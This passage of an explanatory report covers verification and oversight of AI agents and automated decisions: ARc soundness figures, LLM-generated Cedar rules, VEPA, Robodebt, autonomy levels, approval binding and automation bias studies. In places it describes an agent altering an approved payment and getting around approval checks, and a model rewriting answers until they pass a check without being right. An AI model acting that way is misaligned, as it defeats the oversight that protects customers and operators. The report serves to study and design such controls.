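The solver then tests the conclusion against the policy. In this table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The symbol ⊨ means that if everything on its left is true, whatever is on its right must also be true.

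| Result | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The claim must be true |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The claim must be false |
| Satisfiable | Neither of these | The claim may be true or false |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The stated facts contradict the rules |

Other results cover text that is too long or that the policy's variables can't express.

In the paper's main example, a senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether they can afford to visit the park in low season, and the chatbot says no. The regular fee is $50, which falls to $37.50 in low season. The 40% senior discount reduces this to $22.50, a $10 charge for processing the discount raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings it to $35.75, so the visitor seems to be 35 cents short. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, both called it valid.

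But the park also sells credits in multiples of five. Each costs 60 cents and covers a dollar of the fee, and credits can cover up to half the fee. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%. Both Claude models rejected the credits because of this smaller discount. It does raise the fee to $38.125, but the visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is 6 cents under budget. ARc therefore returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and another in which they don't.

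Even this result depends on how a model interpreted one phrase. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", and ARc's version taxes the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the park taxes the full fee of $38.125, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver's arithmetic is correct either way, but it doesn't show which reading the park intended. Requiring three models to agree doesn't help, because they translate only the exchange, using a set of rules that already contains one reading of the policy.

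### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested ARc, using rules that nobody had vetted, on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these, 377 were valid, and the researchers made most of the others by altering valid answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. They ran each answer through ARc three times, which gave 1,131 decisions on valid answers and 558 on the rest.

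Their main measure is soundness, which they define as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. A check that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. ARc wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers in total, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong, and it approved just 14.9% of the valid answers.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Valid answers accepted | Soundness |
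|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Model as judge, three verdicts must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 99.9% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | None | 0% | 100% |

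An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can improve its soundness score by abstaining, so they also report the share of valid answers accepted. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often one will end in a wrong approval. An employee who has to act on an approval needs to know what share of approvals are wrong. On that measure, ARc was only slightly better than a language model that read the policy and gave its opinion. With 179 approvals, the difference between 5.6% and 7.3% could easily be chance. The language-model judge with extended thinking also accepted more than three times as many valid answers as ARc.

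ARc let through 10 bad answers, compared with 49 for that judge, but mainly because it approved so few answers. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. All 10 remaining mistakes had passed the agreement test, so either the models had misread the exchange in the same way or the rule it was checked against was faulty.

Vetting seems to help. On 62 test cases for the Ryanair policy, it cut wrong approvals from two to zero and raised the share of valid answers accepted from 25.0% to 45.5%. But only about a third of the cases were new to the people who had refined the rules, and there were only 20 approvals, so the true error rate could still exceed 10%.

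ARc's strongest results come from a test in which a language model used the check's feedback to rewrite each rejected answer until it passed or ten rounds were over. This is a hard test for a check, because the model may find wording that passes without being right. Of the 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, ARc eventually approved an answer to one, the three judges that had to agree approved answers to nine, and the three other model-based checks approved answers to all 14. On vetted policies from real businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that ARc classified as valid from 9% to 46%, but only ARc checked them.

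AWS advertises the service as having "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). AWS doesn't name a test in the announcement, so the figure may come from vetted policies or easier questions. In the paper's main test, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The paper's only figure near 99% is for soundness, which is a different measure.

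AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, is more careful, warning that "valid" applies only to what the policy's variables can express. In its example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. ARc might return "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, so the company must write the software that blocks bad answers. An and colleagues put the average delay at 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which a customer in a chat would notice.

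### Turning a medical policy into access rules

ARc checks text, but language models can also write the rules that block an agent's actions. In June 2026, Mondl, Maisel and Brock tried this in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, using the policy that Hong and colleagues had prepared for agents handling medical records. By their count, Hong and colleagues had written checks by hand for 23 of the policy's 88 rules.

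Gemini 3 Pro translated the policy into Cedar, the permissions language mentioned earlier. Ordinary software rejected rules that were malformed, contradicted one another or could have no effect. A second model judged whether the rules matched the policy, and the first model used its feedback to revise them. Mondl and colleagues then checked recorded agent runs against the finished rules and counted how many the rules would have blocked.

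The Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs (55.7%) in which the hand-written checks already applied, and 42 of 49 runs (85.7%) in which a user tried to make the agent break a rule. Mondl and colleagues treat these blocks as violations of the rest of the policy, which the hand-written checks missed.

That interpretation assumes that the new rules are right, and the paper reports no manual review of the blocked runs. The rules may be too strict, since they blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Users often ask for such changes, so the rules could stop most of the agent's useful work. Two of the rules require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any change, and each fired 416 times across all the recordings. A live agent might have responded to the block by asking for confirmation and then finished the task,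 but a recording can't show that. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage, not usefulness, and they warn that developers tend to switch off protection that gets in the way.

Some of the rules also differ from the policy. The policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs, and the Cedar rule turns this into a limit of 50 records per query, a number that Mondl and colleagues chose. If an entry looks like a duplicate, the policy requires the agent to ask whether the user intends a new one. The Cedar rule forbids the entry, because the recordings had no way to store the user's answer. Neither rule is malformed or contradictory, so automatic tests for those faults would pass both.

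The medical rules can also get a case wrong. Cedar doesn't store earlier steps, so a separate program has to supply facts about the conversation. That program treats the patient's allergies as reviewed if an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "checked" or "none", so a message saying that nobody has checked might pass.

It is hard to verify how much more the new rules cover than the 23 hand-written ones, because the paper gives no total. Its appendix lists Cedar rules for 17 numbered points of the policy, and according to a comment in the code, the policy has 56 points, not 88. Of the 29 rules that blocked something, 14 did not come from the policy. Claude Opus 4.7 had copied them from the software that Hong and colleagues built for their experiment. The work shows that models can quickly produce many enforceable rules, but not how many of those rules a hospital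 would want.

### How a repair can break earlier decisions

Once someone notices that a rule is wrong, they have to change it without spoiling the cases it already handles well. The bank could repair its 90-day rule by dropping the condition about refusals:

pass ⇔ d ≤ 90

Now approvals based on old data go to a caseworker too. But self-employed applicants prove their income with yearly tax returns, which are usually more than 90 days old. The bank used to approve the good applicants among them automatically, and now a caseworker has to look at every one.

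*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) calls a case a regression if the old rules decided it correctly and the new ones don't. It distinguishes this from a conflict, in which two rules give opposite decisions on a case that meets the conditions of both. If the bank adds a rule that allows decisions based on tax returns but keeps the rule that refers data over 90 days old, a 200-day-old tax return triggers both.

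Software can find conflicts between rules by comparing their conditions, even if no case has ever met the conditions of both. To find regressions, it needs past cases and the right answer to each. A bank with a good decision log has the cases and could test new rules on them before putting the rules into use, but someone would still need to say which of the old decisions were right.

VEPA automates this kind of maintenance for rules that allow or refuse an agent's actions. After each batch of cases, people or another source of feedback label some of the decisions as right or wrong. A language model then proposes changes, such as adding a rule, narrowing one or splitting it in two. Ordinary software rejects any version that is malformed or contains a conflict, and scores the others on how many failures they fix and how many correct decisions they break. VEPA looks for a version that does reasonably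 well on both scores, so it can accept one that breaks some correct decisions.

A new rule also needs evidence before it can affect decisions. VEPA estimates how often the rule is wrong from the labelled cases it covers, initially assuming that every error rate is equally likely. The rule takes effect once the median estimate is 5% or less. This requires 13 supporting cases if there are no contrary ones, about 32 if there is one and about 51 if there are two. The standard is fairly lenient, because after 13 supporting cases there is still a 49% chance, by the same calculation, that the true error rate is above 5%. Companies can set a stricter standard.

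Nguyen and colleagues compared VEPA with four other methods on a mixture of three safety benchmarks. They took the cases that every method had decided correctly at first and counted how many each got wrong after its updates. VEPA got 3.8% wrong. Two older techniques for learning rules from examples got 6.6% and 12.7% wrong, and two systems that store their lessons as text for a language model got 7.5% and 8.5% wrong. Removing the software that rejects faulty rules lowered VEPA's overall score for correct decisions by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than removing any other part did.

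These guarantees apply only after a language model has translated the agent's action into a fixed set of fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. If the model records a confidential file as public, VEPA will reliably apply the wrong rule. VEPA also learns from feedback, so if the bank's reviewers mark unlawful refusals as correct, its rules will come to enforce them.

### Robodebt

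The central rule of Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, and the government applied it for over four years. The rule's arithmetic was simple enough to check with a calculator. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) investigated how this happened, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

From 2015 the Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't respond, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights the employer had listed, often the whole year. In any fortnight where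 this average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated them as overpaid and raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.

In an invented case, someone earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They declare all of it correctly.

| Fortnights | Actual income | Averaged income | On benefits? |
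|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | $1,000 | $500 | No |
| 14 to 26 | $0 | $500 | Yes |

The total is 13,000 dollars, so the average over 26 fortnights is 500. The software treats the person as having earned 500 dollars even in the fortnights when they had no income and needed support. If 500 dollars is above the limit, it calculates a debt for 13 fortnights of benefits to which they were fully entitled. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, so a test using only steady earners would have missed the error.

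The Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging income might not comply with the Act. In February 2015 officials told ministers the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no change in the law was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before.

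Before Robodebt, staff had sometimes averaged people's incomes, often with the person's agreement. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, and could ask employers for details before deciding whether there was a debt. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible, and it left people to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have expected the software to average the incomes of most of the others. By 27 January 2017, the scheme had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

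The software also misread some cases. It could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing such bugs would have made the scheme more accurate, but it would still have been unlawful.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. According to The Conversation, the government admitted the scheme was unlawful after Deanna Amato, one of those affected, brought a test case in 2019. It stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income that November.

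None of the four tools would have prevented this by itself. A log could have recorded every average accurately, and a policy engine could have confirmed that each debt followed the department's rule. If someone had separately translated the Act into formal logic, a solver could have compared it with the department's rule and produced a counterexample like the one above. But the lawyers had found the problem without any software before the scheme began, and officials and ministers went ahead anyway.

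The Royal Commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Outside scrutiny might have worked in this case. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, described the problem with averaging in 2017, and ANU Reporter quotes him as having thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

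Australia has since discovered a similar but much older error. Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, a briefing from Australia's Parliamentary Library, describes income apportionment, which spread earnings across two or more benefit fortnights when their exact dates were unclear. In one hypothetical case, apportionment reduced a person's entitlement over two fortnights from $526.50 to $463.80, creating a false debt of $62.70. The Department of Social Services estimates that the method could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. These probably include many Robodebt cases in which staff used payslips instead of tax data, so even a human review with better evidence could apply an unlawful rule. Officials traced the method back to at least 1991 but could not find out when or why it began. A register listing each rule's date, author and legal basis would have given them a record to check.

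## How is the level of autonomy chosen, and how does an override work?

Organisations also let people overrule the system, because nobody can be sure of having found every mistake in a model or its rules. The autonomy level determines when a person sees a case, what they can change and what happens if they do nothing.

### Three ways to describe the level

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. This table follows the version in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, and applies it to the bank's loan.

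| Level | What the system does | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The caseworker works from the documents alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Approve, refuse, lend less or ask for documents |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Refuse or ask for a new payslip |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends refusal; the caseworker writes the letter |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Sends the refusal when the caseworker clicks "confirm" |
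| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | Sends the refusal at 5 p.m. unless the caseworker stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | Sends the refusal and notifies the caseworker |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | Sends the refusal; the caseworker can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if the system judges it necessary | Sends the refusal and reports it only if the software flags the case |
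| 10 | Acts alone | Sends the refusal without involving anyone |

A person can prevent the action at levels up to 6, but can only respond to it from level 7 upward. The bank's routine refusals are at about level 8, but the 90-day rule moved the 12,000-euro application down to level 4 or 5, so one system can work at different levels for different cases. The FAA advises against going above level 4 for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk.

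The scale treats a decision as a single step. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead assigns a level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the loan case, software gathered most of the information, did the analysis and made the payment, while the caseworker chose the action. Without the new payslip, the caseworker could still have chosen freely, but only from a 120-day-old income figure and a score calculated from it. A single level for the whole decision would not show this weakness.

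Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected in a 2020 paper posted by STS Roundtable that one-dimensional scales assume more automation must mean less human control. But if the bank automated payslip collection, its caseworkers would have better evidence and more control. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people took the levels more seriously than expected.

For agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the user.

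| Level | User's role | If an agent handled the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The caseworker runs the case and asks the agent for summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the caseworker can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case but asks how to treat the old income data |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission to pay |
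| 5 | Observer | The agent decides and pays; the caseworker can read the log or switch it off |

The way the loan was handled is closest to level 4, because the system involved a person only when a rule blocked it. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from an agent's ability, so the bank can require even a very capable agent to ask before every payment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their levels to sort agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

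An "approver" need not be a person, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant", at level 2, is the role of the AI rather than the user. A log should therefore state which scale the organisation uses and who or what fills the role. A level also leaves out some details of control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records approval requirements and emergency stops separately for each of the 30 agents it covers.

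### Six ways to intervene

Organisations often combine several of these mechanisms, which differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds and whether the bank must be able to undo the action.

| Mechanism | If nobody responds | Must the action be reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | No |
| Time window for veto | The action goes ahead | Yes, unless the bank can afford missed errors |
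| Referral by confidence or stakes | Referred cases wait; the others go ahead | Yes, for cases that go ahead, with the same exception |
| Suspension until a person responds | The task stays paused | Only for steps already taken |
| Stopping the system | The system keeps running | Yes, to repair anything done before the stop |
| Reversal afterwards | The action stands | Yes |

Approval and veto can look almost the same on a caseworker's screen, but if the caseworker is ill that day, requiring approval blocks every loan, while allowing a veto lets every loan through. A veto window is therefore better suited to a letter that the bank can correct than to a payment to a stranger, which it may not be able to recover.

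Suspension lets an agent stop in the middle of a task, for example to ask for a missing payslip. The software must save the agent's progress and repeat the rule checks when the agent resumes, because the credit file may have changed in the meantime.

An off-switch prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. Knight Capital lost over $10 million for every minute its faulty router ran. Stopping can also leave work half finished, such as a loan the bank has paid out but not yet entered in its accounts.

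Reversing a decision rarely undoes all of its effects. The bank can withdraw a refusal and make a new offer, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. It can also demand repayment of a loan it paid out by mistake, but the borrower may have spent the money.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

An approval is of little use if the system can then do something else. Suppose a caseworker approves a payment of 12,000 euros, and the agent changes the account number before it calls the payment system. The log entry "caseworker 0383 approved" would be true, but it wouldn't show which payment the caseworker approved.

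*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that blocks such a payment. Only a separate program called the commit adapter, not the agent, has a password for the payment system. When a case begins, the software fixes which version of the bank's policy applies and which part of the log the case may rely on. The caseworker then sees a fixed set of evidence, and the software stores a copy. If the caseworker approves, the software writes a record that includes a hash of the exact payment order.

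Before it pays, the adapter checks four conditions:

1. The steps that the software actually took included the required kind of approval.
2. The approval used the policy version and log state fixed at the start.
3. The hash of the payment order matches the hash in the approval.
4. If the approval came from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, the policy allowed this.

If the agent changes the account number, the hash no longer matches and the adapter blocks the payment. The caseworker can still edit the order. If they reduce the loan to 10,000 euros, the record stores hashes of the original order, the change and the new order, and the adapter will pay only the new one. If the payment system doesn't respond, the adapter retries with a key derived from the approval record, so a payment system that recognises the key won't pay twice.

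Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of this design but did not compare it with a working approval system. Their software correctly accepted or rejected all 999 artificial workflow plans and reproduced the recorded hash for each of 252,386 stored items. These tests show that the checks work as specified, but they do not rule out an agent getting around them. The design depends on keeping the password away from the agent, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's passwords. A valid approval also does not show that the caseworker made the right decision.

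### How staffing sets the level

The time needed for review is the number of decisions, multiplied by the share referred and the minutes per case. For an organisation that makes 10,000 decisions a day and spends four minutes on each referred case:

- At 5% referred: 10,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours a day.
- At 20% referred: 10,000 × 0.20 × 4 = 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours a day.

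If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the organisation needs 6 reviewers at 5% and 23 at 20%.

Suppose it has 6 reviewers and referrals rise to 20%. They can handle 540 of the 2,000 cases referred each day, so the backlog grows by 1,460 daily. To keep up, they would have to spend about 65 seconds on each case instead of four minutes. The managers could hire 17 more people, refer fewer cases, or replace approval with a veto window. The veto window costs least, but 1,460 decisions a day would take effect without anyone opening them. The system would officially operate at level 6, but at level 7 or higher for most referred cases. Robodebt's designers faced a similar problem of scale and chose to involve staff as little as possible.

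A survey by the software company Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, found that people verify 69% of the decisions that agents make in large companies. If agents made 10,000 decisions a day and each check took four minutes, verifying that share would take 460 hours a day. About half of the companies' agent projects were still trials or pilots, which probably handle fewer decisions, so the share may fall as the projects grow.

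Organisations can also save time by reusing earlier decisions or letting low-risk cases skip review. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated both on 271,035 records of past work. Reusing a decision only when the relevant details were identical would have avoided 16.8% of reviews of machine translations but just 0.9% of reviews of computer code. Loan applications are rarely identical, so a bank would probably avoid few reviews this way. Letting short, apparently low-risk translations skip review would have avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but in about 63% of those cases the outcome would have differed from the human reviewer's decision. Some of the reviewers' edits may have been matters of taste, but the rule was clearly too broad.

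### Why a confidence threshold misses confident errors

When there are few reviewers, it seems sensible to send them the cases where the model is least confident. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) takes this approach with agents that help release new software. In the paper's example, an agent may withdraw a faulty trial release without approval if the agent's confidence is above 0.8. In its sample code, the language model that recommends the action also supplies the confidence score.

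A threshold like this catches only errors the model makes with low confidence. Suppose the bank refers the 500 least certain of 10,000 cases, and the model's average confidence in the other 9,500 is 98%. If the model is right 98% of the time in those cases, 190 of the automatic decisions are wrong. If it is right only 94% of the time, 570 are wrong, but the number of referrals stays the same. Referring 20% of cases would take another 100 hours a day and could still miss every error the model makes with 99% confidence.

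Out-of-date information can easily cause such errors. If an applicant lost their job last month but the customer file still contains their old salary, the model might give a default probability of 0.03. That is far below the bank's limit of 0.15, so the system approves the loan.

The bank should therefore also refer cases for reasons that don't depend on the model's output, such as the age of the data or the size of the loan. The 90-day rule does this for refusals, and the repaired version would do it for approvals too. Organisations can also set safeguards for a whole system according to the stakes. A Government of Canada (2025) guide describes a scored questionnaire that gives each project an impact level from 1 to 4, and projects at level 2 or above need peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires systems to allow human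 intervention when appropriate.

The bank can review a random sample of automatic decisions to find errors that none of these criteria catch. Checking 100 a day takes under seven hours. After 20 working days, the bank would have 2,000 reviewed cases, enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points and to distinguish it from a 6% rate. This assumes that reviewers recognise the errors.

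### What an override record should hold

The Decision Event Schema includes the original and new outputs, the person, the reason and the time. Guarded Commits adds a copy of the evidence the person saw, the policy version and the hash of what they approved. If there is a veto window, the record should also show whether anyone opened a case that was not vetoed.

The reason needs more detail than "new payslip confirms income". *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes recording the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the level of confidence and a falsifier, which is the condition that would have changed the decision. The caseworker might write, "Approved because the payslip shows 2,900 euros a month. I would have refused below 2,400." An auditor can compare this with the caseworker's other decisions. If the same person approved similar loans to people earning 2,000 euros,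 they need to explain why the 2,400-euro threshold did not apply in those cases.

Lumbroso gives the example of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways for defendants with the same risk score. The rules did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases. Lumbroso's evidence that the format works comes mainly from the author's own software projects. People can also invent a falsifier, but it may fail when someone checks it.

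### Raising and lowering the level

Baqar and colleagues let agents earn autonomy in four tiers. An agent starts by only making recommendations. After 30 decisions with 85% accuracy, it may propose actions for approval. After 50 actions with 90% agreement from approvers, it may act within narrow limits, such as withdrawing a release that reaches at most 20% of traffic. After 100 releases with a 95% success rate and no policy violations, it may act fully autonomously, subject to continuous audit and an off-switch. In their eight-week case study, whose results are partly simulated, the agents reached the third tier.

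These samples are too small for a bank that makes thousands of decisions a day. An agent that gets 26 of 30 recommendations right meets the first standard, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 95%. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a violation, but at 10,000 decisions a day it would break a rule about 100 times a day. Approvers' agreement is also weak evidence if they approve almost everything.

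Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and issue certificates that cap their autonomy level. In the test, the agent first works without help. If it fails, the testers add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model, prompts, tools or working environment, though a minor change might need only a quick review. If the bank replaced release 7 of its loan agent with release 8, it would have to renew the certificate.

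Baqar and colleagues give criteria only for raising the level of autonomy, but a bank also needs criteria for lowering it, such as a serious rule violation or a rise in errors in the random sample. A single serious case may justify lowering the level, while raising it should require many good cases. The bank also needs enough staff to handle the extra referrals when the level is lowered. Increasing the share of cases referred from 5% to 20% would require 17 more reviewers at once, and without them the bank would have to delay decisions or leave the level unchanged.

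## Do people override when they should?

A bank can hire enough reviewers, give them enough time and log everything they do, and still not know whether they catch the system's mistakes. The reviewers might accept its bad advice or reject its good advice.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, the bank's 90-day rule flags only refusals, so a caseworker might assume that an approval based on old income data needs no checking. The opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US warship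 Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

### Why an override rate is not enough

Suppose a system makes 1,000 loan recommendations and the caseworkers override 50 of them.

| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right (900) | 880 | 20 (good advice rejected) |
| Recommendation is wrong (100) | 70 (bad advice accepted) | 30 |

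The override rate is 5%. The caseworkers caught 30 errors and introduced 20, so the number of wrong decisions fell from 100 to 90. Another office given the same recommendations might also override 50 of them, 5 wrong and 45 right. It would end up with 140 wrong decisions, more than if nobody had reviewed anything, and its override rate would also be 5%.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous, since the rate may fall because the model has improved or because the caseworkers have stopped reading the files. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital software, advises managers not to rely on a single override rate, because an override may be a justified clinical decision or a response to a duplicate message.

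To fill in the table, the bank has to know which recommendations were right, and its log can't fully show that. The bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. Courts have the same problem, as *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) explains in a review of research on judges who receive risk scores. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

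Even a complete table would not prove automation bias, because a caseworker who accepted a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. To test whether recommendations cause such mistakes, researchers run experiments in which they know the right answers and control the advice.

### What makes people accept bad advice?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, of which four were wrong. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

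People who had to enter a correction accepted more wrong figures, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of automation bias. But this group also rejected fewer right figures, and its overall accuracy was higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The extra work apparently made people less willing to reject figures, whether right or wrong.

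The Decision Event Schema requires a reason for every override but none for an approval, so a tired caseworker can save effort by agreeing. The bank could ask for a short reason in both cases, though this would slow down every review.

In Beck and colleagues' study, participants noticed 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics, while sceptics rejected more correct figures. The study measured these attitudes for only 1,230 participants, and other differences between the two groups could explain the results.

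A recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand without changing how often they are right. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Suppose two investigators each examine 100 fraudulent and 100 honest claims. One flags 70 fraudulent claims and 10 honest ones, and the other flags 90 fraudulent claims and 30 honest ones. Both are right in 80% of cases, but the second accuses three times as many honest people.

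The theory uses the hit rate H (the share of frauds flagged) and the false alarm rate F (the share of honest claims flagged). The function Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, with 50% as zero. Then:

- Sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), measures how well someone tells the two groups apart.
- The criterion, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], measures how much evidence they require before flagging a case.

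Both investigators have a sensitivity of 1.81, but their criteria are 0.38 and −0.38.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found such a shift among 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without help, but their criterion was 0.19 lower. Among people who also received an explanation, it was 0.34 lower. People who received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation had about the same criterion as those without help.

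Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion. But their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about such puzzles, not professionals.

Extra research doesn't always correct a mistaken first impression. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants checked a language model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

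### Do specialists do better?

Specialists may be less prone to automation bias when they do their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Most of the nine tested online workers or gave specialists tasks unlike those in their jobs. When specialists did realistic versions of their own tasks, the bias was much weaker or absent. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the advice carefully.

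The comparison involves few studies, which also differed in other ways. Most of the studies that found bias asked participants for predictions, which are harder to check than facts about the present. A loan decision also depends on a prediction, so the bank shouldn't assume its caseworkers are free of this bias.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier rounds, the estimated probability of switching to it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they also took the test three years later than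 the public did.

The study reports that cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. It says these trials include only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The figures therefore seem to include many people who already agreed with the advice, so they are poor evidence of algorithm aversion. The same problem would make the estimates for wrong advice too low.

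Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges, who are specialists deciding real cases, rely too much on risk scores. In a randomised field trial with 1,891 cases, judges who received bail recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without recommendations.

Some judges may override better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, a minority of whom did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

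Specialists can also lose the skills that make their judgment valuable. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

### Can human oversight make things worse?

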